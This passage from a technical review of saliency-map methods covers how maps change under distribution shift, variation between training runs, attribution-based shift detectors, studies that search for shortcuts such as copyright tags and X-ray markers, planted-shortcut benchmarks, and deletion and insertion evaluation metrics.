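| 10% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.33 |

A student project at Stanford in 2025 found IoUs of 0.10 to 0.16 between maps for CIFAR-10 images and maps for images from CIFAR-100 or SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The write-up doesn't give the threshold used to define the highlighted regions, but chance alone would produce these values if each region covered 18% to 28% of the image.

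The formula assumes that the highlighted pixels are scattered. Real maps tend to highlight compact patches, which raises the average IoU between unrelated maps. If every map highlighted one of five equal tiles, two unrelated maps would match one time in five, with an IoU of 1, and otherwise have an IoU of 0. The average would be 0.20 instead of 0.11. Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle. If two scattered regions each cover 20% of the image but always fall within the same central half, the expected IoU is 0.25. The most realistic chance level is the average overlap between each map and the map of another familiar image chosen at random.

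The project's low overlap is therefore roughly what unrelated pictures would give. A frog from CIFAR-10 and a house number have no corresponding parts, so even perfect maps need not highlight the same places. Maps for two different frogs might overlap just as little. Without measuring that overlap too, nobody can attribute the project's result to the shift.

The project presents low overlap as an early warning that a network will fail. To support this, overlap would have to be lower for images the network misclassifies than for images from the same source that it classifies correctly. House numbers can't provide that test, because a network that can output only CIFAR-10's ten classes, such as "frog" and "ship", misclassifies every house number, whatever its maps look like. Low overlap and failure then occur together because of how the experimenters chose the images.

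The project's corruption tests are a better design because they compare an image with a damaged copy of itself. The object stays in the same place, so if the network keeps using the same parts, the maps should overlap far more than chance. A fall towards chance would need an explanation, which could still be noise or a change of target score, but the tester can check both.

### How much maps vary between training runs

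Two networks with the same design and training data can give different maps for the same image, because training begins with random weights and takes the images in random order. Woerl and colleagues measured this by training 30 ResNet18 networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The networks were about equally good, with accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, the researchers averaged the 30 maps and calculated how much each pixel's score varied around its average. They then divided the overall size of the average map, μ, by the overall size of the variation, σ:

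SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

A signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) below 1 means that the differences between the maps are larger than what they share. The ratio also gives a rough estimate of the cosine similarity between two networks' maps. Both maps contain the average map, and their departures from it are unrelated, so their similarity should be about SNR² / (1 + SNR²). The last column of the table lists this estimate.

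| Method | SNR | Estimated cosine similarity between two networks' maps |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad, applied to Integrated Gradients | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.36 | 0.85 |

LIME blanks out patches of the image in many combinations and fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs. On Imagenette, only Grad-CAM at the top layer had a ratio clearly above 1, and its ratio was just 0.82 for a VGG19 on CIFAR-10. Its lead may come partly from its maps being smooth and never negative, which makes any two of them look more alike. Starting every network from the same weights raised the gradient's ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the remaining randomness in training was enough to produce much of the variation.

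Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps of many networks. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks, so averaging 30 would raise the gradient's 0.59 to about 3.2. This suits their purpose of learning about the data, such as which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will respond to treatment. But it is the wrong method for someone about to deploy one particular network, because an average would hide whatever is peculiar to that network.

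For that person, the variation between training runs is a more useful yardstick. Suppose that a network's maps for the original and blurred images have an IoU of 0.40, while maps from two training runs have an IoU of only 0.35 on the original images. Blurring then changes the maps slightly less than retraining does, and retraining hardly affects accuracy on familiar images, so a change of that size is no reason for alarm by itself. The direction of the change can matter more than its size. If blurring moves the highlighted region from the animal to the grass in all ten of ten networks, the cause is probably the training data or the design. If it happens in only one, that network has a peculiarity worth testing.

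### What paired studies have found

Some corruptions disturb maps more than others. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested networks that detect malaria in images of blood cells, and measured the rank correlation between maps for clean and damaged versions of the same image. Severe blur changed the maps relatively little, but severe Gaussian noise changed them substantially, as did salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Both versions show the same cell, so different content can't explain the result. But the noise adds sharp detail, so the paper's measurements can't show how much of the change comes from the network using the parasite differently and how much from it responding to the specks.

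Another design keeps the image the same and changes the network. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) studied networks that adjust themselves to unlabelled images from a new source while in use. It compared each image's map before and after the adjustment, so any difference had to come from the network. With CoTTA, a method that keeps adapting as images arrive, highlighted regions split, moved or grew. CoTTA's stability score was 0.907 on lymph-node tissue from several hospitals and 0.868 on a harder task with nine tissue classes. It remains unclear whether these changes are good or bad, because adaptation is meant to change how the network treats the new images.

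Comparisons between networks also need a control in which nothing important has changed. In *Delta-Audit*, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) compared pairs of simple classifiers, such as random forests, on small datasets. For each input, they explained the same class and used the same reference values for both versions. In five pairs that differed only in minor settings, the ten most important features were identical. Larger design changes altered the attributions, often in line with the change in output. The five controls show that the procedure finds no difference when there is essentially none.

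### Comparing hospitals without pairs

Most real shifts don't provide matched pairs of familiar and shifted inputs. A new hospital, for example, has different patients. Researchers can at best compare groups of maps and adjust for known differences. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital. They tested both networks at the original hospital, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi, and examined 303,768 decisions per network.

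They summarised each map by one number, its enrichment:

E = (share of the attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

A uniform map has an enrichment of 1 however closely the X-ray frames the chest. If the chest fills 50% of the image at one hospital and 70% at another, a uniform map has those same shares of its attribution inside the chest, and dividing by the chest's share of the image gives 1 at both. The correction is incomplete because the highest possible enrichment still depends on the framing. A map entirely inside the chest has an enrichment of 2 at the first hospital and 1.43 at the second.

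When all of the convolutional network's positive findings were pooled, typical enrichment was 0.010 lower at Stanford, a change well within the margin of error. But maps were less concentrated at Stanford for five of the six individual findings with enough cases, and enrichment fell by 0.230 for an enlarged heart. Pooling hid these changes because the hospitals had different mixes of findings. Some of the fall could still come from framing. If all of the attribution lay inside the chest, an increase in the chest's share of the image from 58% to 67% would lower enrichment by about 0.23.

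The transformer's Grad-CAM maps became more concentrated at Stanford, by 0.203. In Hanoi, its maps became less concentrated for four findings and more concentrated for two. So no single direction of change could serve as a sign of trouble.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether the maps could be used to detect individual errors. They used the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct finding scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal gives 0.5. The table compares enrichment with the network's confidence, measured by how far its output was from the decision threshold.

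| Signal, for the convolutional network's positive findings | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

Enrichment was informative only in Hanoi, and confidence did better even there. The researchers also combined the two signals with a third, whether the network gave the same answer for a mirrored image. At the training hospital, predictions with concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for the other signals, so high enrichment counted against a prediction in the combined score. High enrichment was a good sign in Hanoi, so including it there lowered the AUROC by 0.023. For both networks and all sites, the results rule out an AUROC improvement of more than 0.011 from including enrichment.

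The reversal seems to come more from the mix of cases than from any change inside the network. Within single findings, enrichment was close to useless at both sites, with median AUROCs of 0.51 at the training hospital and 0.53 in Hanoi. This is a serious problem for a map-based early warning, because whoever sets it up before deployment doesn't know which findings will be common at the new site or how often each will be wrong.

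Enrichment is only one way to summarise a map, and another might work better. But smaller studies can easily find a false difference or miss a real one. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) measured how much Grad-CAM highlighted the borders of 12 images from a new dataset, on a scale where a uniform map would score 1. The average score was 0.875 for the six correct predictions and 0.765 for the six wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.46). The paper concludes that Grad-CAM is not a reliable diagnostic with so few images, but comparing six images with six could have missed quite a large effect.

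### Detecting a shift from attributions

A group of maps may reveal that the data have changed, even if no single map can reveal an error. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to detect shift in tabular data. The method computes SHAP values for the new data and for familiar data that the model didn't train on. A second, simple classifier is trained to tell the two sets of SHAP values apart. If this classifier does no better than guessing, the detector reports no shift.

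One experiment used two variables whose correlation rose from 0 in the familiar data to 0.2 in the new data. Each variable had the same distribution in both datasets, so tests on one variable at a time missed the change. But for a model that predicted the product of the two variables, the SHAP values clearly differed between the datasets. In another experiment, Mougan and colleagues shifted a variable that had no connection with the output. The SHAP values didn't change, so comparing them raised no alarm. A classifier trained on the raw inputs also detected the changed correlation, but it raised an alarm over the irrelevant variable too.

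The detector can also identify the features that contributed to an alarm. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person's commute took more than 20 minutes. When they applied it to 2018 data from other parts of the United States, the SHAP values differed most for Puerto Rico, and citizenship status contributed most to the difference.

*GAIA* (2023) detects shifted images using the gradients from which saliency maps are computed. For each feature map inside the network, it calculates the share of positions where the gradient of the predicted class's logit isn't zero. This share tends to be higher for shifted images. Suppose the network has two feature maps with 16 positions each, and a familiar image has nonzero gradients at 4 positions in each map (a share of 0.25), while a shifted image has them at 12 (0.75). For each image, the method squares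 the two maps' shares, adds them and takes the square root, which gives 0.35 for the familiar image and 1.06 for the shifted one. It classifies an image as shifted if this score is above a chosen threshold.

The paper set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then reported the percentage of shifted images that also passed. For a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-10, 3.3% of shifted images passed on average, compared with 26.4% for the best earlier method. For images of house numbers, 2.5% passed, compared with 61% when the detector used only the highest class probability. These results depended on the network. With a WideResNet, 53% of shifted images from TinyImageNet passed the gradient test, slightly more than the 50% that passed the probability test.

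On ImageNet, a second version worked better. It averages the gradients over each feature map, as Grad-CAM does, but for all classes together. On average, 37.4% of shifted images passed, compared with 32.2% for the best competing method. When it used only the predicted class, as an ordinary map does, 71% passed. The paper also reports weaker results on vision transformers. All of its shifted images show classes missing from the training data, so the figures don't measure how well the method would detect images from a new hospital or images where a shortcut has broken.

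Neither kind of detector measures whether the network's predictions are still correct. Mougan and colleagues give an example in which the attributions change but the distribution of predictions does not. A model predicts y = x₁ + x₂, which is the correct rule. In the familiar data, x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. With a reference of zero, the average attributions change from 0.5 and 1.5 to 1.5 and 0.5, although the model still computes the same sum. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a version in which the rule linking inputs to labels also stays the same, so the predictions are just as accurate.

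Accuracy can also fall while the maps stay the same. If doctors at a hospital start using a stricter definition of a disease, the X-rays, the network's outputs and the maps don't change, but more of the outputs are wrong. No detector that uses only unlabelled inputs and attributions can pick this up, and Mougan and colleagues say that their method can't predict a loss of accuracy.

An alarm also doesn't establish what the network relies on, though the SHAP detector narrows it down more than GAIA does. GAIA reduces all the gradients to one number, which could be high for the same strange image whether the network uses the object or the tag. The SHAP detector can't be set off by a feature that the model ignores. In the object-and-tag network, the tag's attribution falls from 0.6 to 0 at a hospital that doesn't use tags, and the detector would point to the tag. That is good evidence that the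 tag mattered on the familiar images, but the detector would give the same result if the tag were a legitimate medical sign that was rarer at the new hospital.

The clue is also harder to get from images. A table column such as citizenship status means the same thing in every row, but a corner pixel may show a tag in one X-ray and a shoulder in the next, so a change in that pixel's average attribution doesn't identify a feature. Mougan and colleagues leave images as an open question. Someone who gets an alarm on image data still has to look at the individual maps, guess which feature changed, and test the guess by editing that feature.

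## How to search for an unknown shortcut with saliency maps

Someone who suspects that a network relies on a particular tag can edit it out and see whether the prediction changes. Without a suspicion, they have to look through saliency maps and hope that something odd stands out. This has worked in a few well-known cases, but the results are more mixed when researchers plant a shortcut and check whether the maps reveal it.

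### A copyright tag on photographs of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of system that summarises small patches of the image and learns a weighted sum of the results. They recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

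LRP maps for the neural network highlighted the horse and its rider. Maps for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

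The Fisher vector classifier, not the neural network, therefore relied on this famous shortcut. The network had already learned about animals from ImageNet, which probably made the tag less useful to it. The Fisher vector classifier's average precision for horses was also suspiciously high, at 80%, compared with 42% to 60% for the five other kinds of animal.

### Grouping similar maps

Nobody can look carefully at thousands of maps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy to sort them. It shrinks the maps to the same size and links each one to the maps most similar to it. It then looks for groups with many links among themselves and few to the rest.

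To count the groups, SpRAy builds a table L = D − W, where W has a 1 for each linked pair and D has each map's number of links on its diagonal. L has one zero eigenvalue for each separate group. Suppose three maps have a bright corner and three have a bright centre, and each map is linked to the two others like it. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. If one extra link joins the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The large jump after the second value still suggests two groups.

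SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's saliency maps for horses into four groups. One centred on horses and riders, and another on hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two centred on the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones.

SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square images, so the software padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the borders. For aeroplanes, this usually added plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use this padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

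### Marks outside the lungs in COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, several papers reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. One of their datasets combined 112,120 X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from a single American hospital with 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, collected from journal articles and websites. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict the diagnosis. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

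The researchers drew maps with Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients maps over many reference inputs, in this case X-rays without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image's edges and bottom corners, the diaphragm, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

To check whether the letters mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. In the X-ray without COVID-19, the new letters multiplied the network's predicted odds of the disease by about a million, and only four of the random swaps had a larger effect. In the other X-ray, the odds fell by a factor of about 280, more than with any random swap.

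The maps also highlighted shoulders at the top of X-rays with COVID-19. The researchers guessed that the network relied on shoulders in the upper corners, so they moved the shoulders there in an X-ray without the disease. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images, so they show that letters and shoulders can have a large effect on predictions but not how often they do.

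A different method pointed to the same features. DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative network to alter X-rays of patients without COVID-19 until the images resembled those of patients with it, and vice versa. The network changed the lungs, but often changed the letters and image borders too.

The search was easier than it would be in many other tasks. The researchers already had reason to suspect a shortcut because performance had dropped, and radiologists know where to look for signs of COVID-19, so a bright spot outside the lungs on a saliency map was suspicious. A shortcut such as the patient's sex would be harder to find because it has no single place in an X-ray. It might not even reduce performance at a new hospital, since networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to recognise sex performed well on both datasets.

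### Averaging maps over named parts

SpRAy groups maps by where they are bright, so a watermark that appears in different corners may end up in several groups. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, avoid this by sorting pixels according to what they show. A segmentation model first marks named parts of each image, such as "eyes" or "watermark". The method then calculates each part's average score:

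āᵢ = (1/Zᵢ) · Σ A(x, y), summed over the pixels in part i

where A is the saliency map and Zᵢ is the number of pixels in the part. It ranks the parts of each image by the size of this average, ignoring its sign, and averages the ranks over many images.

A test of the method used a planted shortcut. Networks were trained to tell horses from zebras after a watermark was added to a random corner of some zebra photographs. The saliency maps were made from test images that all had a watermark.

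| Zebra training photographs with a watermark | Watermark's average rank among up to 12 parts (1 is highest) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 |
| 10% | 9.7 |
| 15% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 3.9 |
| 25% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 |

The watermark ranked low when 0% or 10% of the zebra photographs had one, which shows that the maps didn't highlight it merely because it was conspicuous. The method also detected the shortcut before it had much effect on accuracy. When 25% of the zebra photographs had a watermark, it already ranked near the top, but accuracy on test images with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 percentage points. At 100%, the gap was 50 points, because the network classified every image without a watermark as a horse.

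Hinns and Martens also tried the method on photographs of people climbing, diving and fishing. They trained one network on images of each activity in typical surroundings, such as rock walls for climbing, and a second on a mixture that included other surroundings. The person ranked higher in the second network's maps than in the first's for all three activities, but was the top-ranked part in only one of the six combinations of network and activity.

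In the zebra experiment, the researchers gave the segmentation model a list of parts that included "watermark". Someone who hadn't thought of watermarks would have had to let the model choose the parts and hope that the watermark was one of them.

### A controlled test with unknown shortcuts

Successful searches are more likely to be published than failed ones, so we can't judge from the famous cases how often maps reveal a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore planted shortcuts in three image tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. The shortcut was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background, and in training it appeared with only one class, such as hands of children before puberty.

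They used a "spurious score" to check whether each network had learned to associate the shortcut with its linked class. The score is the fraction of images that switched to that class when the shortcut was added, among images without the shortcut that the network had assigned to other classes. They classed a network as a shortcut network if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

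Three measures, all based on SSIM, then compared the maps:

| Measure | Maps compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | A shortcut network's map of an image with the shortcut, and an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut | The method finds the shortcut |
| Unknown shortcut | A shortcut network's and a clean network's maps of an image without the shortcut | The map gives no warning |
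| False alarm | The same two networks' maps of an image with the shortcut | The clean network also seems to use the shortcut |

The results for the hand X-rays were:

| Method | Tag: known | Tag: unknown | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: unknown | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
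| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can confirm that a model relies on a visible shortcut if the user already suspects it. The user has to choose an image that contains the shortcut and generate a map for the score of the class linked to it. They concluded that the maps are not effective for finding unknown shortcuts.

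Guided Backpropagation did best on the known tag, but its maps hardly changed when the 2018 sanity checks randomised a network's weights. It may outline everything with sharp edges, including the tag. Clean networks help test this because they ignore the tag, so their maps shouldn't look like the ideal map. For Guided Backpropagation on hand X-rays, the similarity (SSIM) to the ideal map was 0.81 for shortcut networks and 0.61 for clean ones, so only the difference of 0.20 can be due to the shortcut. For the gradient on dog pictures, clean networks scored higher than shortcut networks, at 0.76 versus 0.71. SSIM can rate any two mostly dark maps as similar, and the ideal map is black except for the tag.

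### Why blur is difficult

For blurred backgrounds, no method produced a map very similar to the ideal one, with similarity scores ranging from 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks. The blur is confined to the background, but it consists of missing detail, and a map can't separate it from the colour and contents of the same pixels.

The numbers are less certain than the paper's conclusion suggests. The appendix has another set of numbers for hand X-rays with blur, apparently for the same comparison, ranging from 0.49 to 0.92. Adebayo and colleagues don't explain the difference. But they cite a separate study by Zhou and colleagues that also found saliency maps ineffective for shortcuts people can't easily see.

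Such shortcuts also occur in real data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) examined collections of COVID-19 X-rays without using saliency maps. It trained networks as detectors for particular shortcuts and tested whether each detector could separate patients with the disease from those without it. Detectors for image sharpness and contrast could do so in COVIDx, an early public collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

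### Whether people notice the problem

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the classifier might rely on a shortcut, and told the other nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

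Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example images. A control group saw only the classifier's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Clean network, not warned | Shortcut network, not warned | Clean network, warned | Shortcut network, warned |
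|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV results | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who were warned and given TCAV results rejected the shortcut network. With SmoothGrad, the median rating was 3, which is neither a recommendation nor a rejection.

The maps may still have helped a little. People who saw them rated the shortcut network one point lower than the clean one, whether or not they had been warned, while the unwarned control group rated both networks the same. But the warned control group, which had no explanations to mislead it, rated the shortcut network one point *higher*, so a difference of one point could easily be chance.

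Even if this effect is real, it would be too small for a developer, who needs to reject the faulty network. People with SmoothGrad maps were only less enthusiastic about it.

### What a similarity of 0.37 shows

The measure for unknown shortcuts is harder to interpret. A high value was supposed to mean that the maps contained no sign of a problem. Only Guided Backpropagation had high values for the tag, from 0.64 to 0.75 across the three tasks. The other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, roughly weak similarity on the paper's scale. By that standard, the maps of shortcut and clean networks looked quite different, even on images without the tag. This seems to contradict the conclusion that the maps contained no sign of the problem.

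But retraining alone also changes a network's maps, so we need to know how similar the maps of two clean networks are. If their SSIM were 0.38, a value of 0.37 between a shortcut network and a clean one would be no evidence that the shortcut had changed the maps, but if it were 0.80, the shortcut would have changed them a great deal. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind and so could have measured this, but they compared the values only with those for random images and unrelated photographs. Their results therefore don't show whether the maps contain a sign of an unknown shortcut.

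SSIM itself may be part of the problem. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022) applied the three measures to artificial heatmaps. The values were between 0.99 and 1.00 for ideal heatmaps, which highlighted exactly what they should, and between 0.96 and 1.00 for pure noise. If maps vary little compared with the constant C in the SSIM formula, the result is close to 1 whatever they show, which may explain why the measures failed to separate ideal heatmaps from noise.

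### Training a classifier to recognise shortcut networks

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity score with a second classifier, which predicts whether a saliency map came from a shortcut network or a clean one. If its accuracy on maps from new networks is no better than 50%, it has extracted nothing useful from them.

For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 clean ones, all from different starting weights. They trained the classifier on the Integrated Gradients maps of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30. The peculiarities of one random seed wouldn't help the classifier with new networks, so it had to rely on something that shortcut networks have in common.

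The tasks were to name shapes in dSprites, a set of simple flat shapes, and in 3dshapes, a set of rendered solid objects. The table shows how often the classifier was right:

| Planted shortcut | dSprites, all images | dSprites, other classes without the shortcut | 3dshapes, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 80% | 59% | 100% |
| Vertical stripe | 83% | 69% | 100% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 61% | 99% |

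The middle column covers the hardest case, in which the image neither contains the shortcut nor belongs to the class linked to it. Here the classifier beat chance on dSprites and was right at least 98% of the time on 3dshapes. Yet Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the 3dshapes maps that a person could have used to tell which network was which.

So people can miss signs of a shortcut that the maps contain, but it is less clear what the classifier detected. The shortcut networks had trained on altered images, which might have made their maps fainter or smoother overall. The classifier could have used that difference without getting any information about the shortcut's location or appearance.

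### Using the method with only one network

Most people who want to check a network have only that one, and don't know whether it relies on a shortcut. To train Cardozo and colleagues' classifier, they would need many networks for the same task, each labeled by whether it uses the shortcut. They can't label networks for a shortcut they haven't identified. Retraining their own network from new seeds wouldn't help either, because every copy would learn from the same data and probably pick up the same shortcut.

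They could instead plant several kinds of shortcut in their own training data, train a set of networks on each version, and teach the classifier to recognise all the shortcuts. It might then recognise one that nobody planted. Cardozo and colleagues' results don't show whether this would work, because they trained and tested a separate classifier for each shortcut. A useful next experiment would be to train the classifier on networks that rely on tags or stripes and test it on networks that rely on blur. One difficulty is that the supposedly clean networks might all share the unknown shortcut in the original data.

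Even a classifier that transferred well would raise many false alarms if shortcuts were rare. Suppose one network in ten relies on a shortcut, and the classifier correctly labels 80% of the networks that do and 80% of those that don't. Out of 100 networks, it would flag 8 of the 10 shortcut networks and 18 of the 90 clean ones, so only 31% of its alarms would be correct. The published accuracies are for single maps, so combining the classifier's answers across many maps from the same network could raise that share. The gain would be small if the classifier tended to make the same mistake on every map.

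After an alarm, the owner would also still have to find the shortcut, either by looking for bright spots in places that shouldn't matter, as in the COVID-19 study, or by grouping the maps and inspecting each group.

### When the network follows a more complicated rule

A tag that always indicates the same class is a simple shortcut, but a network could also use a tag only under certain conditions. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) tested saliency maps on both kinds of rule. Their images were black squares containing up to three white objects: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. The researchers chose the rule that determined the label. In one simple rule, the label was 1 if the large box was present and 0 otherwise. In a more complex rule, the label depended on the large box if the small box was present, and on the letter if the small box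 was absent.

They trained a network on every combination of objects that the rule covered and checked that it was nearly always right on new images of each combination. By comparing combinations that differed in only one object, they could verify which objects the network used. They counted a map as successful if more than half of its total score fell on the relevant objects.

When the network followed a simple rule, most of the ten methods succeeded on average, except the gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and the deconvolutional method. Even the better methods gave less of the score to the relevant object when the picture also contained an irrelevant one, though the network's rule had not changed.

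All methods did worse with the complex rules, and most fell below the threshold on average. Integrated Gradients, one of the best, highlighted nearly every visible object whatever rule the network followed, so a viewer couldn't work out the rule from its maps. Kim and colleagues found the same drop from simple to complex rules in larger networks and in adversarially trained ones. When they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method fell far below the threshold in its worst case, even with simple rules.

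Suppose a network uses a hospital's tag only when an X-ray is too blurred to show the disease. Saliency maps of sharp X-rays might highlight both the lungs and the tag, or only the lungs. To find the rule, someone would have to compare blurred and sharp images with and without the tag, and they would be unlikely to do that unless they already suspected that the network's use of the tag depends on blur.

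### Shortcuts in text

Language networks learn shortcuts too. A network trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones can largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Saliency maps for text score each word, which could expose such a shortcut, but different methods can give the same word very different scores. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a review in which one gradient method gives the name "eastwood" the highest score, gradient times input and LIME give it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gives it a middling one.

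To find out which methods to trust, they used made-up words to plant three kinds of shortcut in film reviews and Wikipedia comments. In the simplest, a single word determined the label. In another, that word determined the label only if a second word was also present. In the third, the order of two words determined the label. They also put some of these words into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that the network had to learn the whole rule for the more complex shortcuts.

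They then tested the networks on texts whose labels depended only on the shortcut. Networks trained with the shortcut were right at least 99.7% of the time, while those trained on the original data were at chance (50%). Learning the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary test data by at most 0.6 points on average, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed it.

One measure was the share of shortcut words among a map's top-scoring words. For a two-word shortcut, if the top two words are one shortcut word and "dull", the share is 50%. Another measure was how far down the ranking one has to go to find all the shortcut words. If the other shortcut word ranks sixth, this measure is six.

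Some of the most popular versions of the methods did badly even on simple shortcuts. A method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT, a widely used language model. Details such as the choice of reference input, or whether the map explained a logit or a probability, could also change the result considerably.

Bastings and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a method by experiment. Someone who worries about a type of shortcut can plant an example in their own data, train a network of the same design on that data, and see which method finds the planted shortcut. They then use that method on the real network. They need a good guess about the type of shortcut, but they don't need to know the actual one. The researchers tested only shortcuts made of particular words, because they doubted that anyone could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted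 words.

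## How to confirm reliance by changing the input

Editing a suspicious feature out of an image, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, tests whether the network relied on that feature in that image. Researchers evaluate whole saliency maps in a similar way. If a map ranks the parts of an image correctly, removing the top-ranked parts should quickly lower the network's score. Both tests require filling in the removed area, and the choice of fill can change the result.

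### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (2018) proposed the two most popular measures of this kind, deletion and insertion. For deletion, the tester ranks an image's pixels by their score in the map, covers the top few per cent (with black, for example) and records the probability the network gives the class. The tester keeps covering the next few per cent and recording the probability until the whole image is covered. The area under the curve of these probabilities is roughly their average. A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion starts from an empty image and puts the pixels back, top-ranked first, so a large area is good.

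Suppose an X-ray is divided into four tiles: a tag, the left lung, the right lung and the shoulders. The network gives the disease a probability of 0.90. Map A ranks the tiles in the order listed, while map B ranks the two lungs first, then the tag, then the shoulders.

| Tiles removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
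| Deletion, map B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Insertion, map A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

Map A scores better on both tests, although a radiologist would prefer map B. For someone worried about the tag, the averages matter less than the step in the first row where removing the tag cuts the probability from 0.90 to 0.40.

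*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language networks, introduced two similar measures for text. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the tester removes the highlighted words. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only those words. Better explanations have higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency. Suppose a network is 95% sure that a film review is positive, and the highlighted word is "wonderful". If the network is 50% sure without that word and 90% sure with only that word, comprehensiveness is 0.45 and sufficiency is 0.05. Testers usually average the results over several amounts of highlighted text.

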